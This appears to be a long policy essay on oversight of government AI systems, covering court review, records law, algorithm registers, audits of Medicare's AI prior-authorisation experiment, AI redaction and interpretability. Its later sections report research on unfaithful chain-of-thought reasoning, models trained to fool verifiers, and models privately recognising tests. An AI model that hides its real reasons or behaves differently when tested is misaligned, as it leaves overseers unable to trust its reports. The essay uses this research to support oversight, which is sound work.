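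The judges in that case didn't need to follow the model's equations, because they could compare its output with known facts. A court could treat a language model in much the same way, by asking how the agency tested its answers. The NEH officials could have run a simple test by replacing "Chinese American" with "West Texas" in the description of the veterans' project and asking again. If the answer had changed, they would have learned that the prompt was sorting projects by ethnicity.

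Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest how closely courts should look. They work at Democracy Forward, which litigates against the current administration, and describe their proposal as preliminary. They would have courts weigh three factors together:

- **How much Congress left to the agency.** If a statute tells an agency to do what is "appropriate", officials must make many value judgements, and a court should ask whether AI made them. A statute that settles most of the choices needs less scrutiny.
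- **What the AI did.** Finding facts or summarising documents for an expert is less worrying than drafting a rule or producing the analysis behind it.
- **What is at stake.** Uses that affect people's rights or safety deserve a closer look.

Courts usually defer more to an agency with a broad mandate, but Orbea and Froude argue that broad discretion brings a duty to take more care with AI. Their argument seems sensible, because Congress grants discretion to officials it expects to exercise judgement. It also supports the minimum of human involvement that Ascher and Lewis find in existing law.

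Orbea and Froude wrote about regulations, but all three of their factors would also have counted against the grant cancellations. NEH has a broad mandate, ChatGPT supplied the stated reasons, and the decisions affected free speech. The factors are harder to apply to the benefits office. Its entitlement rules are fairly definite and its system mostly summarises, which suggests lighter review, but a disability payment matters a great deal to the person who needs it. Orbea and Froude don't say how to weigh conflicting factors.

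They are also too relaxed about summaries. They reason that officials who use AI to summarise a record can make sure nothing important is missing. An expert who knows the documents can do this, but a caseworker with four minutes can't. A court would do better to ask whether anyone who decided the case had seen the original evidence. It could also ask this under Caputo's deference to audit, as long as a good audit of the system didn't excuse the agency from answering.

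### Prompts and logs

A court can ask these questions only if it can see what officials typed and what the model returned. Under American law, the administrative record includes everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. McMahon applied this rule in the NEH case and found the original 27 documents deficient partly because they included nothing about generative AI. By the same reasoning, the summary the caseworker read belongs in the record of the refusal, since he considered it directly and may have considered nothing else.

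An agency's best argument for withholding prompts is the deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision so that they can speak frankly. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many cases against agencies, held in 2019 that deliberative documents aren't part of the administrative record. An agency sued there may not have to list the documents it leaves out, so a challenger might never learn that the prompts exist.

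The law on how this privilege applies to AI is unsettled, but two kinds of prompt seem to deserve different treatment. An official who asks a chatbot for objections to a half-formed idea is still deliberating, and the conversation could reveal as much of that thinking as an email to a colleague. A fixed prompt that the office applies to fifty thousand files is more like an instruction to staff. It helps determine what happens to each claimant, and nobody needs confidentiality to write it frankly. The model's answers about a particular person also help determine what happens to that person, and protecting them as frank advice would make little sense because a model has no career that disclosure could harm.

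Deletion may be a bigger obstacle than privilege. In the NEH case, the scholarly societies asked for sanctions because officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. Judge McMahon criticised the practice but refused to impose sanctions. The societies had won without the messages, so losing them had not harmed the societies' case. The most severe sanctions also require proof that someone intended to keep evidence from the other side, and even knowingly using automatic deletion doesn't prove that.

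This standard favors an agency that routinely deletes its prompts. Under its seven-day limit, for instance, the Transportation Department would delete most of them long before anyone sued, and the duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. A claimant whose summary was deleted could ask the court for a milder remedy, but she would have to show that the office should have expected her lawsuit and that losing the summary hurt her case. Requiring offices to keep every AI summary they use in a decision would help her more than any penalty for deleting one.

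### What a judgment can't reach

The NEH plaintiffs could win for everyone at once because officials had cancelled all the grants in three days through one process. In McMahon's view, only the reason for cancelling the grants mattered, not the merits of each one. Claimants at the benefits office might try something similar, since the same system summarised all their files. A court could decide once for all of them whether the system regularly omits medical evidence. But whether an omission changed the result depends on each file, and the office would argue that this makes a class action unsuitable. The most useful order might require the office to decide the affected claims again from the original documents. The court would then only have to find the method unlawful, not work out who should have won.

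If a claimant sues alone, the office may be able to end the case by paying her, much as the Australian government dropped individual Robodebt claims.

An order to release source code would also achieve much less here than in Spain. BOSCO applies eligibility rules written by programmers, so a competent reader can compare the code with the law. The code that runs a large language model mostly describes how to multiply large sets of numbers. How the model handles a medical letter depends on billions of values set by training on text, and nobody can read a policy in them. The claimant's lawyers might find something simpler in the office's own code, such as a length limit that cuts off the last pages of long files. Otherwise, they would learn more from the prompt, the office's test results and running files through the same system with and without particular documents. A judge could protect the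 vendor's secrets by letting only a neutral expert run the files.

That kind of evidence becomes harder to obtain as time passes. The NEH judgment came 13 months after the cancellations, which is quick for such a large case. Civio waited seven years, and a benefits office could change its model several times in that period. If the vendor has withdrawn the version that summarised the claimant's file, an expert can test only its successor, and the case will depend on whatever the office kept.

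## What legislatures, auditors and the public can see

A legislator, an auditor or a journalist can ask about an AI system before anyone has been harmed enough to sue, and can examine all of its decisions together. But much of what they learn comes from the institution using the system, and few of them can punish it for withholding information. They have the most trouble with agencies that the law allows to withhold almost everything.

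### Secrecy around an opaque system

Deeks's "double black box" is an AI system that nobody can fully interpret, inside a programme that few people are allowed to know about. The US Defense Department, for example, uses computer vision to pick out threatening activity, and eventually possible targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage. Citizens can't examine such work, so they rely on a few people with access to check it for them. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* lists congressional committees, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies) and whistleblowers. A security clearance gives these people access to secret programmes, but it doesn't help them understand a neural network.

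Government lawyers may be the most important overseers of national security AI, because few national security disputes reach a judge. Before they approve an AI tool, they need to know whether the government lawfully obtained the data that trained it. If a contractor trained it, they may be unable to find out. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, describes how the office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the court that supervises them. Those tools didn't use AI, but Deeks expects such mistakes to become common with tools that do. Engineers also decide which outcomes a system should favour, which gives them influence that lawyers and policymakers used to have.

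Congress depends on the executive for its facts. In a book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) gives examples of facts that legislators may never learn, such as whether an intelligence report relied on AI or how much a weapon did by itself, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Some may not want to know, since both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

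Courts have to wait for somebody to sue, and then they usually defer to the executive. An inspector general can often open the secret files, but access isn't enough to understand how an AI model reaches its outputs. A judge who ordered an agency to hand over every number inside its model would have the same problem.

After an American drone strike kills civilians, observers often can't tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an AI system helped choose the target, they also have to work out whether the mistake was the analyst's, the agency's engineers' or a contractor's. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". Freedom-of-information law also doesn't apply to contractors.

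Ashley Deeks's remedies mostly copy existing procedures. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she thinks people agree more easily on procedures than on substantive limits. She wants Congress to pass a statute, modelled on the law of covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. Agencies would have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, and a joint committee with permanent staff would build expertise. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control. Outside Congress, she looks to foreign allies and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret programmes and have some leverage over the government.

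Patel, who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks reporting to Congress would be an improvement but doubts that older reporting models, such as the one for covert operations, would fit. A covert operation is a distinct event, so a law can specify when the president must report it. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs count as events. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff could evaluate what they received. She has little faith in technology companies as a check because they are pressing the government to adopt more AI.

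Deeks also wants agencies to explain publicly how they intend to use AI and cites the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons as an example. Patel points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what is appropriate or who decides.

Patel cites a more encouraging precedent. Congress required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the redacted versions showed the public how some programmes operate and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. She suggests that agencies similarly publish unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact national security systems that a presidential memorandum required in October 2024. This seems more workable than reporting event by event, because a summary can describe how people use a continuously running system and how often it fails. Someone with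 clearance would still have to check that the summary was true.

### What registers leave out

Even when an AI system involves no military secrets, as in a benefits office, outsiders can't ask about it until they know it exists. Algorithm registers are supposed to provide that information. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry. The register covered 409 systems in 42 of the federal government's more than 200 public bodies.

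The researchers counted things like who uses each system and who built it. They then read the descriptions for information about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the discretion left to staff. One researcher made a first classification, and all four settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't measure how often people working separately would classify an entry the same way, so their counts are more reliable than their interpretations.

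About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees. Agencies had built 43 percent of the systems themselves, and vendors had built 38 percent. Microsoft accounted for 46 systems. Nearly a quarter of entries didn't specify the data involved.

Many of the systems labelled "for employees" affect people outside government. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search. Another system highlights "essential details" for officials who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers. The system in the invented benefits office does something similar, and an outsider would want to know whether officials read anything besides the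 highlights.

Das and colleagues also couldn't find a register entry under the name of Chinook, the spreadsheet tool behind many Canadian visa decisions. The immigration department doesn't regard Chinook as AI. Even if that is right, an applicant who searched the register after a refusal would wrongly conclude that no such tool existed.

Das and colleagues interpret these omissions as a way of shaping what the government has to answer for. But the omissions may simply reflect the design of the form. The register has fields for a system's users, status, capabilities, data, results and vendor, but none for what an official must do with the output, and departments that mention this do so in passing. If the form is the cause, the government could fix much of the problem by adding a few questions, though getting departments to answer them may be harder. Canada already requires departments to assess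 automated decision systems and publish the results, but an earlier count that Das and colleagues cite found published assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools.

Britain's transparency standard has a better form, which asks departments to describe how a tool fits into a decision, what human review there is, what training the reviewers get and how someone can appeal. But the form gives no information about tools that a department leaves out, as the Home Office did with its two asylum tools.

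The US inventory is much larger than the other two, but it also omits some systems, including military ones and HUD's tool for choosing regulations to delete. Its main clue to how officials and AI share the work is the high-impact label. That label rests on the agency's own legal conclusion and comes without evidence of what staff do.

The European Union's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, with a section for policing, migration and border control that only regulators can read. Few systems used to administer benefits are likely to appear in the database before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

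A useful entry for the invented benefits office could be as short as this: "The system summarises each file and recommends a result. Caseworkers see the summary first. They open the medical letters in 30 percent of cases and depart from the recommendation in 3 percent." A legislator who read this would know what to ask next. No register seems to require such figures, although an office that logs its caseworkers' activity could easily produce them.

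### What an audit office can do

Agencies supply the information in registers about themselves, so somebody has to check it. An ordinary member of a legislature can write to an agency but may not get a reply. A committee may have the power to compel evidence, but it can usually use that power only if the majority wants to. An audit office such as GAO has a standing legal right to agency records, employs staff who can test claims against evidence, and publishes most of what it finds. It could check a register for gaps by comparing it with the agency's software purchases.

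Audit offices can also examine the systems themselves. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms in Dutch government against basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Only three met them all. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that checks the quality of passport photographs, and could not verify for itself that the checks were correct.

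A recent American case shows how much an audit office can achieve without testing any software. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began an experiment called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, now have to ask in advance. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review every denial and pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves.

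In December 2025, four senators asked GAO whether the notice announcing the programme was legally a rule, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can repeal them by a fast procedure. GAO asked CMS's parent department, HHS, for facts and its legal views. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued in May, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule because it substantially affected the rights of patients and the people who treat them. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes GAO's finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

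This legal opinion does not assess whether the AI makes good recommendations, but it contradicts the usual assurance that technology only assists. Patients might learn more about who controls their care from GAO's description than from a technical account of the model.

Congress has struggled to act on the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers were still asking CMS in June for data on how well the programme worked. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled.

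Journalists who approached the companies learned little more. Think Global Health contacted all six, and only one responded in any depth. That company suggested that CMS was better placed to give figures on denials, and another referred the reporters to CMS.

### Suing for Medicare's records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sent CMS a *FOIA Request* (2026) on 29 January 2026 for contracts with the vendors and any tests of their technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. The law gives agencies 20 days to respond. CMS had released none of the records by late March, when EFF sued. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), EFF asked a federal court in California to order their release.

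By September the lawsuit had produced about 1,000 pages. In late October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 additional pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

The records contain much that the public couldn't have learned otherwise. CMS says it discourages wrongful denials by linking the companies' pay to quality scores, but according to EFF, a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent. The companies earn money from a denial if the patient gives up, but not if the patient gets it reversed on appeal. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of the two denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

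CMS had been worried too. Hanson describes letters in which the agency confronted four of the six companies between January and March. It told one that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. It questioned another about its pattern of denials.

One disclosure shows that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Outsiders who analysed the AI model would have missed this, because the model wasn't deciding those requests.

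The records are much less informative about the AI itself. EFF says important questions about it remain, and its list of the released documents mentions contracts, status reports, complaints and company applications, but no tests of the companies' systems. A records request can't produce a bias test that nobody ran, and freedom-of-information law doesn't require a vendor to release the results of a test it ran and kept.

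The records also can't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some clinics complained that patients were waiting in pain, and hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. But as Hanson notes, CMS's letters don't show that patients lost care they needed.

An audit office could estimate how often these two companies wrongly deny requests by giving 200 randomly chosen denials to independent doctors, who would decide each request without seeing the earlier result. If the doctors would have approved 20 of them, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 15 percent. For 20,000 denials, that is roughly 1,400 to 3,000 people. The audit would not require understanding the model, but it would require access to confidential medical files, which GAO could get and EFF could not.

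### When AI proposes the redactions

HHS has begun to use AI to process records requests. The system finds records, removes duplicates and proposes what to black out, such as names or trade secrets. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* reports that the system once processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) The department says human analysts review and approve every suggestion.

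Checking all of those redactions at five seconds each would take an analyst more than 200 hours. HHS reports its accuracy in this test only for "the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people didn't read every page. As with the caseworker, the person who approves the result may not have time to examine it.

HHS also measures mainly one kind of mistake, the failure to redact private information. In the pages that people checked, the system had missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers, but a system that blacked out everything would do equally well. The department gives an overall error rate below 5 percent without explaining what counts as an error, and has no separate figure for information that it wrongly withheld. Agencies have less reason to care about that figure, because revealing a patient's name causes a scandal, while someone who receives a heavily redacted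 page can't tell which redactions are unjustified.

The border agency, the Interior Department and the Justice Department are also adopting similar tools, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). A freedom-of-information expert told the *Post* that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

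AI redaction could also improve public access to records. Requesters often wait months, and most would gladly accept a few extra redactions to get an answer in a week. In November 2026, HHS put tens of thousands of records on a searchable website (HHS 2026), and faster redaction should make it easier to add more. HHS says its system gives a reason for every decision. If it released those reasons with the documents, requesters would at least know which redactions to challenge. An outside body could also have experienced staff redact a few hundred pages by hand and compare their work with the system's, counting both what the system wrongly hid and what it wrongly revealed.

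### Information the agency never had

Agencies can't disclose information their vendors haven't given them. Goodwin and Salem, on Notice & Comment, trace part of this problem to a 1994 law meant to make the American government buy things as businesses do. The law requires agencies to look for a suitable commercial product and buy it, where possible, on the market's usual terms. An agency that rents a language model this way usually can't see its training data, internal numbers or audit logs unless the vendor agrees.

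Officials have tried to fix this three times. The Biden administration's budget office told agencies to require documentation from vendors for some uses of AI. The Trump administration replaced that guidance with its own, which focuses on privacy, government data and buying American. Neither binds a vendor unless an agency gets the terms into a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a clause that would bind vendors directly. Technology companies objected that the clause was vague and would threaten their intellectual property.

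Goodwin and Salem think all three attempts fail because they add special demands to a type of purchase designed to exclude such demands. They recommend individually negotiated contracts instead, which they admit would be slower, but they consider the delay worthwhile for a technology this new.

They are probably right about the rules, but WISeR suggests that the freedom to set terms isn't enough. CMS chose six companies from 66 applicants rather than buying a standard product, and it signed agreements that covered payment, oversight and grounds for remedial action. It could therefore demand explanations and threaten to withhold Innovaccer's pay. Yet in September EFF wrote that little was still known about how the companies' AI worked.

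What an agency asks for also matters. Goodwin and Salem want at least information about how a vendor trained its model, so that courts can start to assess whether it learned from racist or sexist material. But nobody could tell from a list of training texts whether the model would leave a specialist's letter out of a summary. The invented benefits office would gain more from the right to test the version it is using, keep everything the model produces about a claimant, let auditors run the same tests, and be told before the vendor replaces the model. Vendors should find these terms easier to accept, because they don't reveal how the model was built.

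### Who should be allowed to look

Such contract terms are the cheapest remedy, and most other remedies depend on them. An auditor can't test a model that the vendor has withdrawn or read summaries that nobody kept. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, and very little once it can't process its caseload without the system.

Someone must then use the access. For secret programmes, Deeks suggests an expert oversight board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body inside the executive branch whose members can see classified material. That board has already reported on facial recognition at airports. Cleared auditors with technical training are the only remedy that deals with both of Deeks's boxes, but a board inside the executive might not stay independent, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals could expose it to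 pressure from the president. GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress, but its budget hasn't grown. Patel suggests tying the budgets of agencies' own privacy and civil liberties offices to what the agencies spend on AI. Congress could do the same for GAO, so that a department that doubled its use of AI would also pay for more people to check it.

Most information about an AI system can be disclosed in tiers, with some groups seeing more than others. The benefits office would publish its error rates and a description of how caseworkers use the summaries. Researchers and journalists could get the prompt and the test results on request. Auditors could examine real files and run the system themselves. Tiered disclosure protects claimants' medical records and addresses officials' fear that people who know the system's details will game it.

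Officials may put everything embarrassing in the most restricted tier. Somebody outside the agency should therefore decide disputes and demand specific reasons for secrecy, as Spain's Supreme Court did when it ordered the release of BOSCO's code. The public has to trust the auditors about whatever it can't see, which is easier if the auditors publish their conclusions in full, even when they can't publish the evidence.

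Whistleblowers are useful when official channels fail. Government lawyers had doubts about Robodebt before it began, and the public might have learned of those doubts years earlier if one of the lawyers had felt safe enough to speak. But a whistleblower has to know that something is wrong. A caseworker sees only his own files and may take a missing letter for a one-off mistake. The vendor's engineers understand the model but never meet a claimant. Deeks suspects that AI will weaken leaks as a check on national security agencies, and the same could happen in a benefits office, where each person may see only a small part of the evidence of a fault.

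Legal protection for whistleblowers should cover vendors' staff as well as officials, and it should apply to people who report a suspicion without proof. If a caseworker could safely tell an auditor that he had seen three AI summaries that left out letters from the case file, the auditor could check a thousand files to find out how common the problem was.

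## Whether explainable AI is less reliable

Insisting on an AI system that people can understand might make an office's decisions worse, while better contracts and more auditors cost money but need not have that effect. *Beyond transparency* assumes that more accurate algorithms are more opaque. An official who believed this could reasonably refuse to buy a clearer system on the grounds that it would wrongly turn down more disabled people.

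The belief that explainable AI is less reliable combines three claims that need different evidence. Simple models, which a person can follow from start to finish, may be less accurate than complicated ones. Training a large model to produce work that people can check may make it worse at the task. And people may make worse decisions when an AI system explains its advice to them.

### Simple models and complicated ones

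Before governments had language models, Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it is a myth that accuracy requires complexity, at least for structured data. Structured data here means tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She wrote that neural networks and much simpler models often perform about equally well on such data once somebody has prepared the table properly.

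Her main example is COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. She compares it with a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The understandable model predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest at similar rates, and wrongly predicted no arrest at similar rates. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand COMPAS too if the company published it, so in this case secrecy brought the public no gain in accuracy.

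An algorithm called CORELS found those three rules. It looks for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only when that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides openly how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

Simplicity can also improve accuracy. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more from seeing what a model was doing, because this exposed faults in the data that they could correct.

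Rudin builds interpretable models herself, and she acknowledges that they take more expertise and computing effort than opaque ones. But her argument seems right for the kind of system she had in mind. If a benefits department wants to pick out claims for review using income, age and payment history, it should try a short list of rules before it buys anything else. She suggests that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. That would let a legislator see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model added.

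The argument doesn't carry over well to the invented benefits office, which needs a system that can read doctors' letters. Nobody can write three rules that do this. Rudin treated images as a harder case for similar reasons, though she thought designers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The office could limit a language model to finding particular facts, such as how far the claimant can walk, and citing the page where it found each one. Published rules would then turn the facts into a recommendation. An outsider could check the rules completely and the facts one by one, and a missing letter might show up as a blank entry. But some of what matters in a disability claim can't be recorded as separate facts, so the office might still lose accuracy.

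Large networks may also be easier to interpret than people think. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the image model InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied the model could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Later changes to the architecture, meant to help such networks learn better, made 99 to 100 percent of those units easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This is evidence against a necessary trade-off between learning well and being interpretable, because the same changes served both purposes. However, Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis, and knowing what each unit responds to is far from enough to explain why a summary left out a letter.

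Some of what the public needs doesn't depend on how the model works internally. *Beyond transparency* recommends a "system-level justification", in which the government defends the way a whole system distributes benefits and burdens, by standards people settled politically. The office could publish one for a completely opaque model without losing accuracy. It would help voters and legislators judge the system, but the claimant couldn't use it to find the mistake in her file.

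### Training a model to be checkable

The best evidence that legibility reduces accuracy comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school maths problems because they knew the right answers. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get those answers right. Its accuracy improved a lot, but its written solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

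In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and clarity together, using a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power. Each round had two steps:

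1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so a trick that had worked once tended to stop working. By the end, the model solved many more problems than it had before this training, and people could judge its helpful solutions as accurately as its original ones. But it improved only half as much as a model trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60 percent for the checkable model and 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

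Encouragingly for overseers, writing for a weak model also helped people, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. When the verifier was as large as the prover, however, the prover became good at maths but its solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, a legislative committee has another reason not to check an agency's work with the agency's own model.

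A loss of 20 percentage points would be a strong argument against legible AI in a benefits office, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so it had no separate place for rough work. Kirchner and colleagues pointed this out and suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second rewrite the solution for readers.

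Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver got 57.0 percent of a set of maths problems right, and the score was 56.9 percent after a separate "translator" rewrote its solutions. A model they trained to solve and explain at once, much as in the earlier experiment, scored only 22.3 percent. That figure is a poor estimate of the tax, because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee accept that this may have been a main cause of its low score. Their results show that rewriting can preserve the right answer, though they used small, old models. They didn't test whether people could check the translations, so they haven't yet shown that people can use them.

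Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers, which disability claims don't have. An office could train on claims that several experienced people had decided independently from the whole file. But those people would disagree about some claims, and the model would learn to persuade a verifier that reflected the majority's habits.

The translator creates a further problem for public decisions. Kim and Lee call it faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. A court would want the reasons to match too, because a translator could keep the solver's refusal but replace the reasons that led to it with better ones.

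### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can check that an answer is right, which they distinguish from explaining how the model reached it. Checking the answer is enough for many refused claims, because if the letter's reasons hold up against the whole file, the claimant probably wasn't entitled to the money. But suppose the system is harsher on people from a certain district and writes a plausible medical reason for each refusal. In borderline cases every letter might pass a check, and the bias would show only in how the system actually reached its decisions.

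Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan from Transluce, an overseer would like to know, among other things, whether this text is "load-bearing" or a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. Nobody can tell by reading the text, so researchers have to change something and see what happens.

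In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time. These models are well out of date, but the method still works on new ones.

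Another test, used by Lanham and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cuts a model's written reasoning short or inserts a mistake into it before the model answers. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably wasn't producing it. Results varied widely from task to task, so an agency can infer little about benefit claims from a good result on maths problems.

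The office could run a version of the first test without any special access. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim and gives the reason that "the medical evidence does not show a substantial limitation". Officials could replace the medical letters with ones that clearly show one and run the file again. If the system still recommends refusal but gives a different reason, the original reason was at best a partial explanation.

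An explanation can predict what a system will do and still be wrong about how it works. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a false explanation based on race could match most of the model's predictions. She suggests that the news organisation ProPublica gave this kind of false explanation when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. A system can still treat one group worse without using race directly, and the public may care about that just as much, but the remedy would be different.

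Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs of misbehaviour but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. The more capable models write out less of their reasoning even though nobody is choosing accuracy over clarity, so this problem is different from the legibility tax.

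Researchers have therefore tried to directly read the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the original activation.

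The method revealed information that was missing from the model's output. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although the output gave no sign of this. It could also reveal characteristics of the user that the model had inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. An auditor of the benefits office would want to know if a system had inferred a claimant's ethnicity from her file, but finding this in the activations wouldn't prove that it affected the recommendation. To show that, the auditor would have to change the details that suggested her ethnicity and run the file again.

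These descriptions also come from a model, so they raise the same question as the explanations they are meant to check. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with independent methods. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, and towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve and use tools that inspect activations directly, because models may put less and less of their reasoning into words.

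It would be unwise, then, to write a law that assumes anyone will soon be able to read a model's true reasons from its internal numbers. An office that rents a model usually can't see those numbers anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for some popular open models, so an office that ran one of those models could at least let an auditor try the tools on it.

### What explanations do to the person deciding

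Even if the office had accurate explanations to give its caseworkers, they might not help. Researchers have long studied this question, and the results so far are disappointing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the systems, as in the benefits office, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

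The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
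| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the result varied by task. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people and 69 percent for the pair. It also identified birds with 73 percent accuracy, but people reached 81 percent and the pair 90 percent. People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

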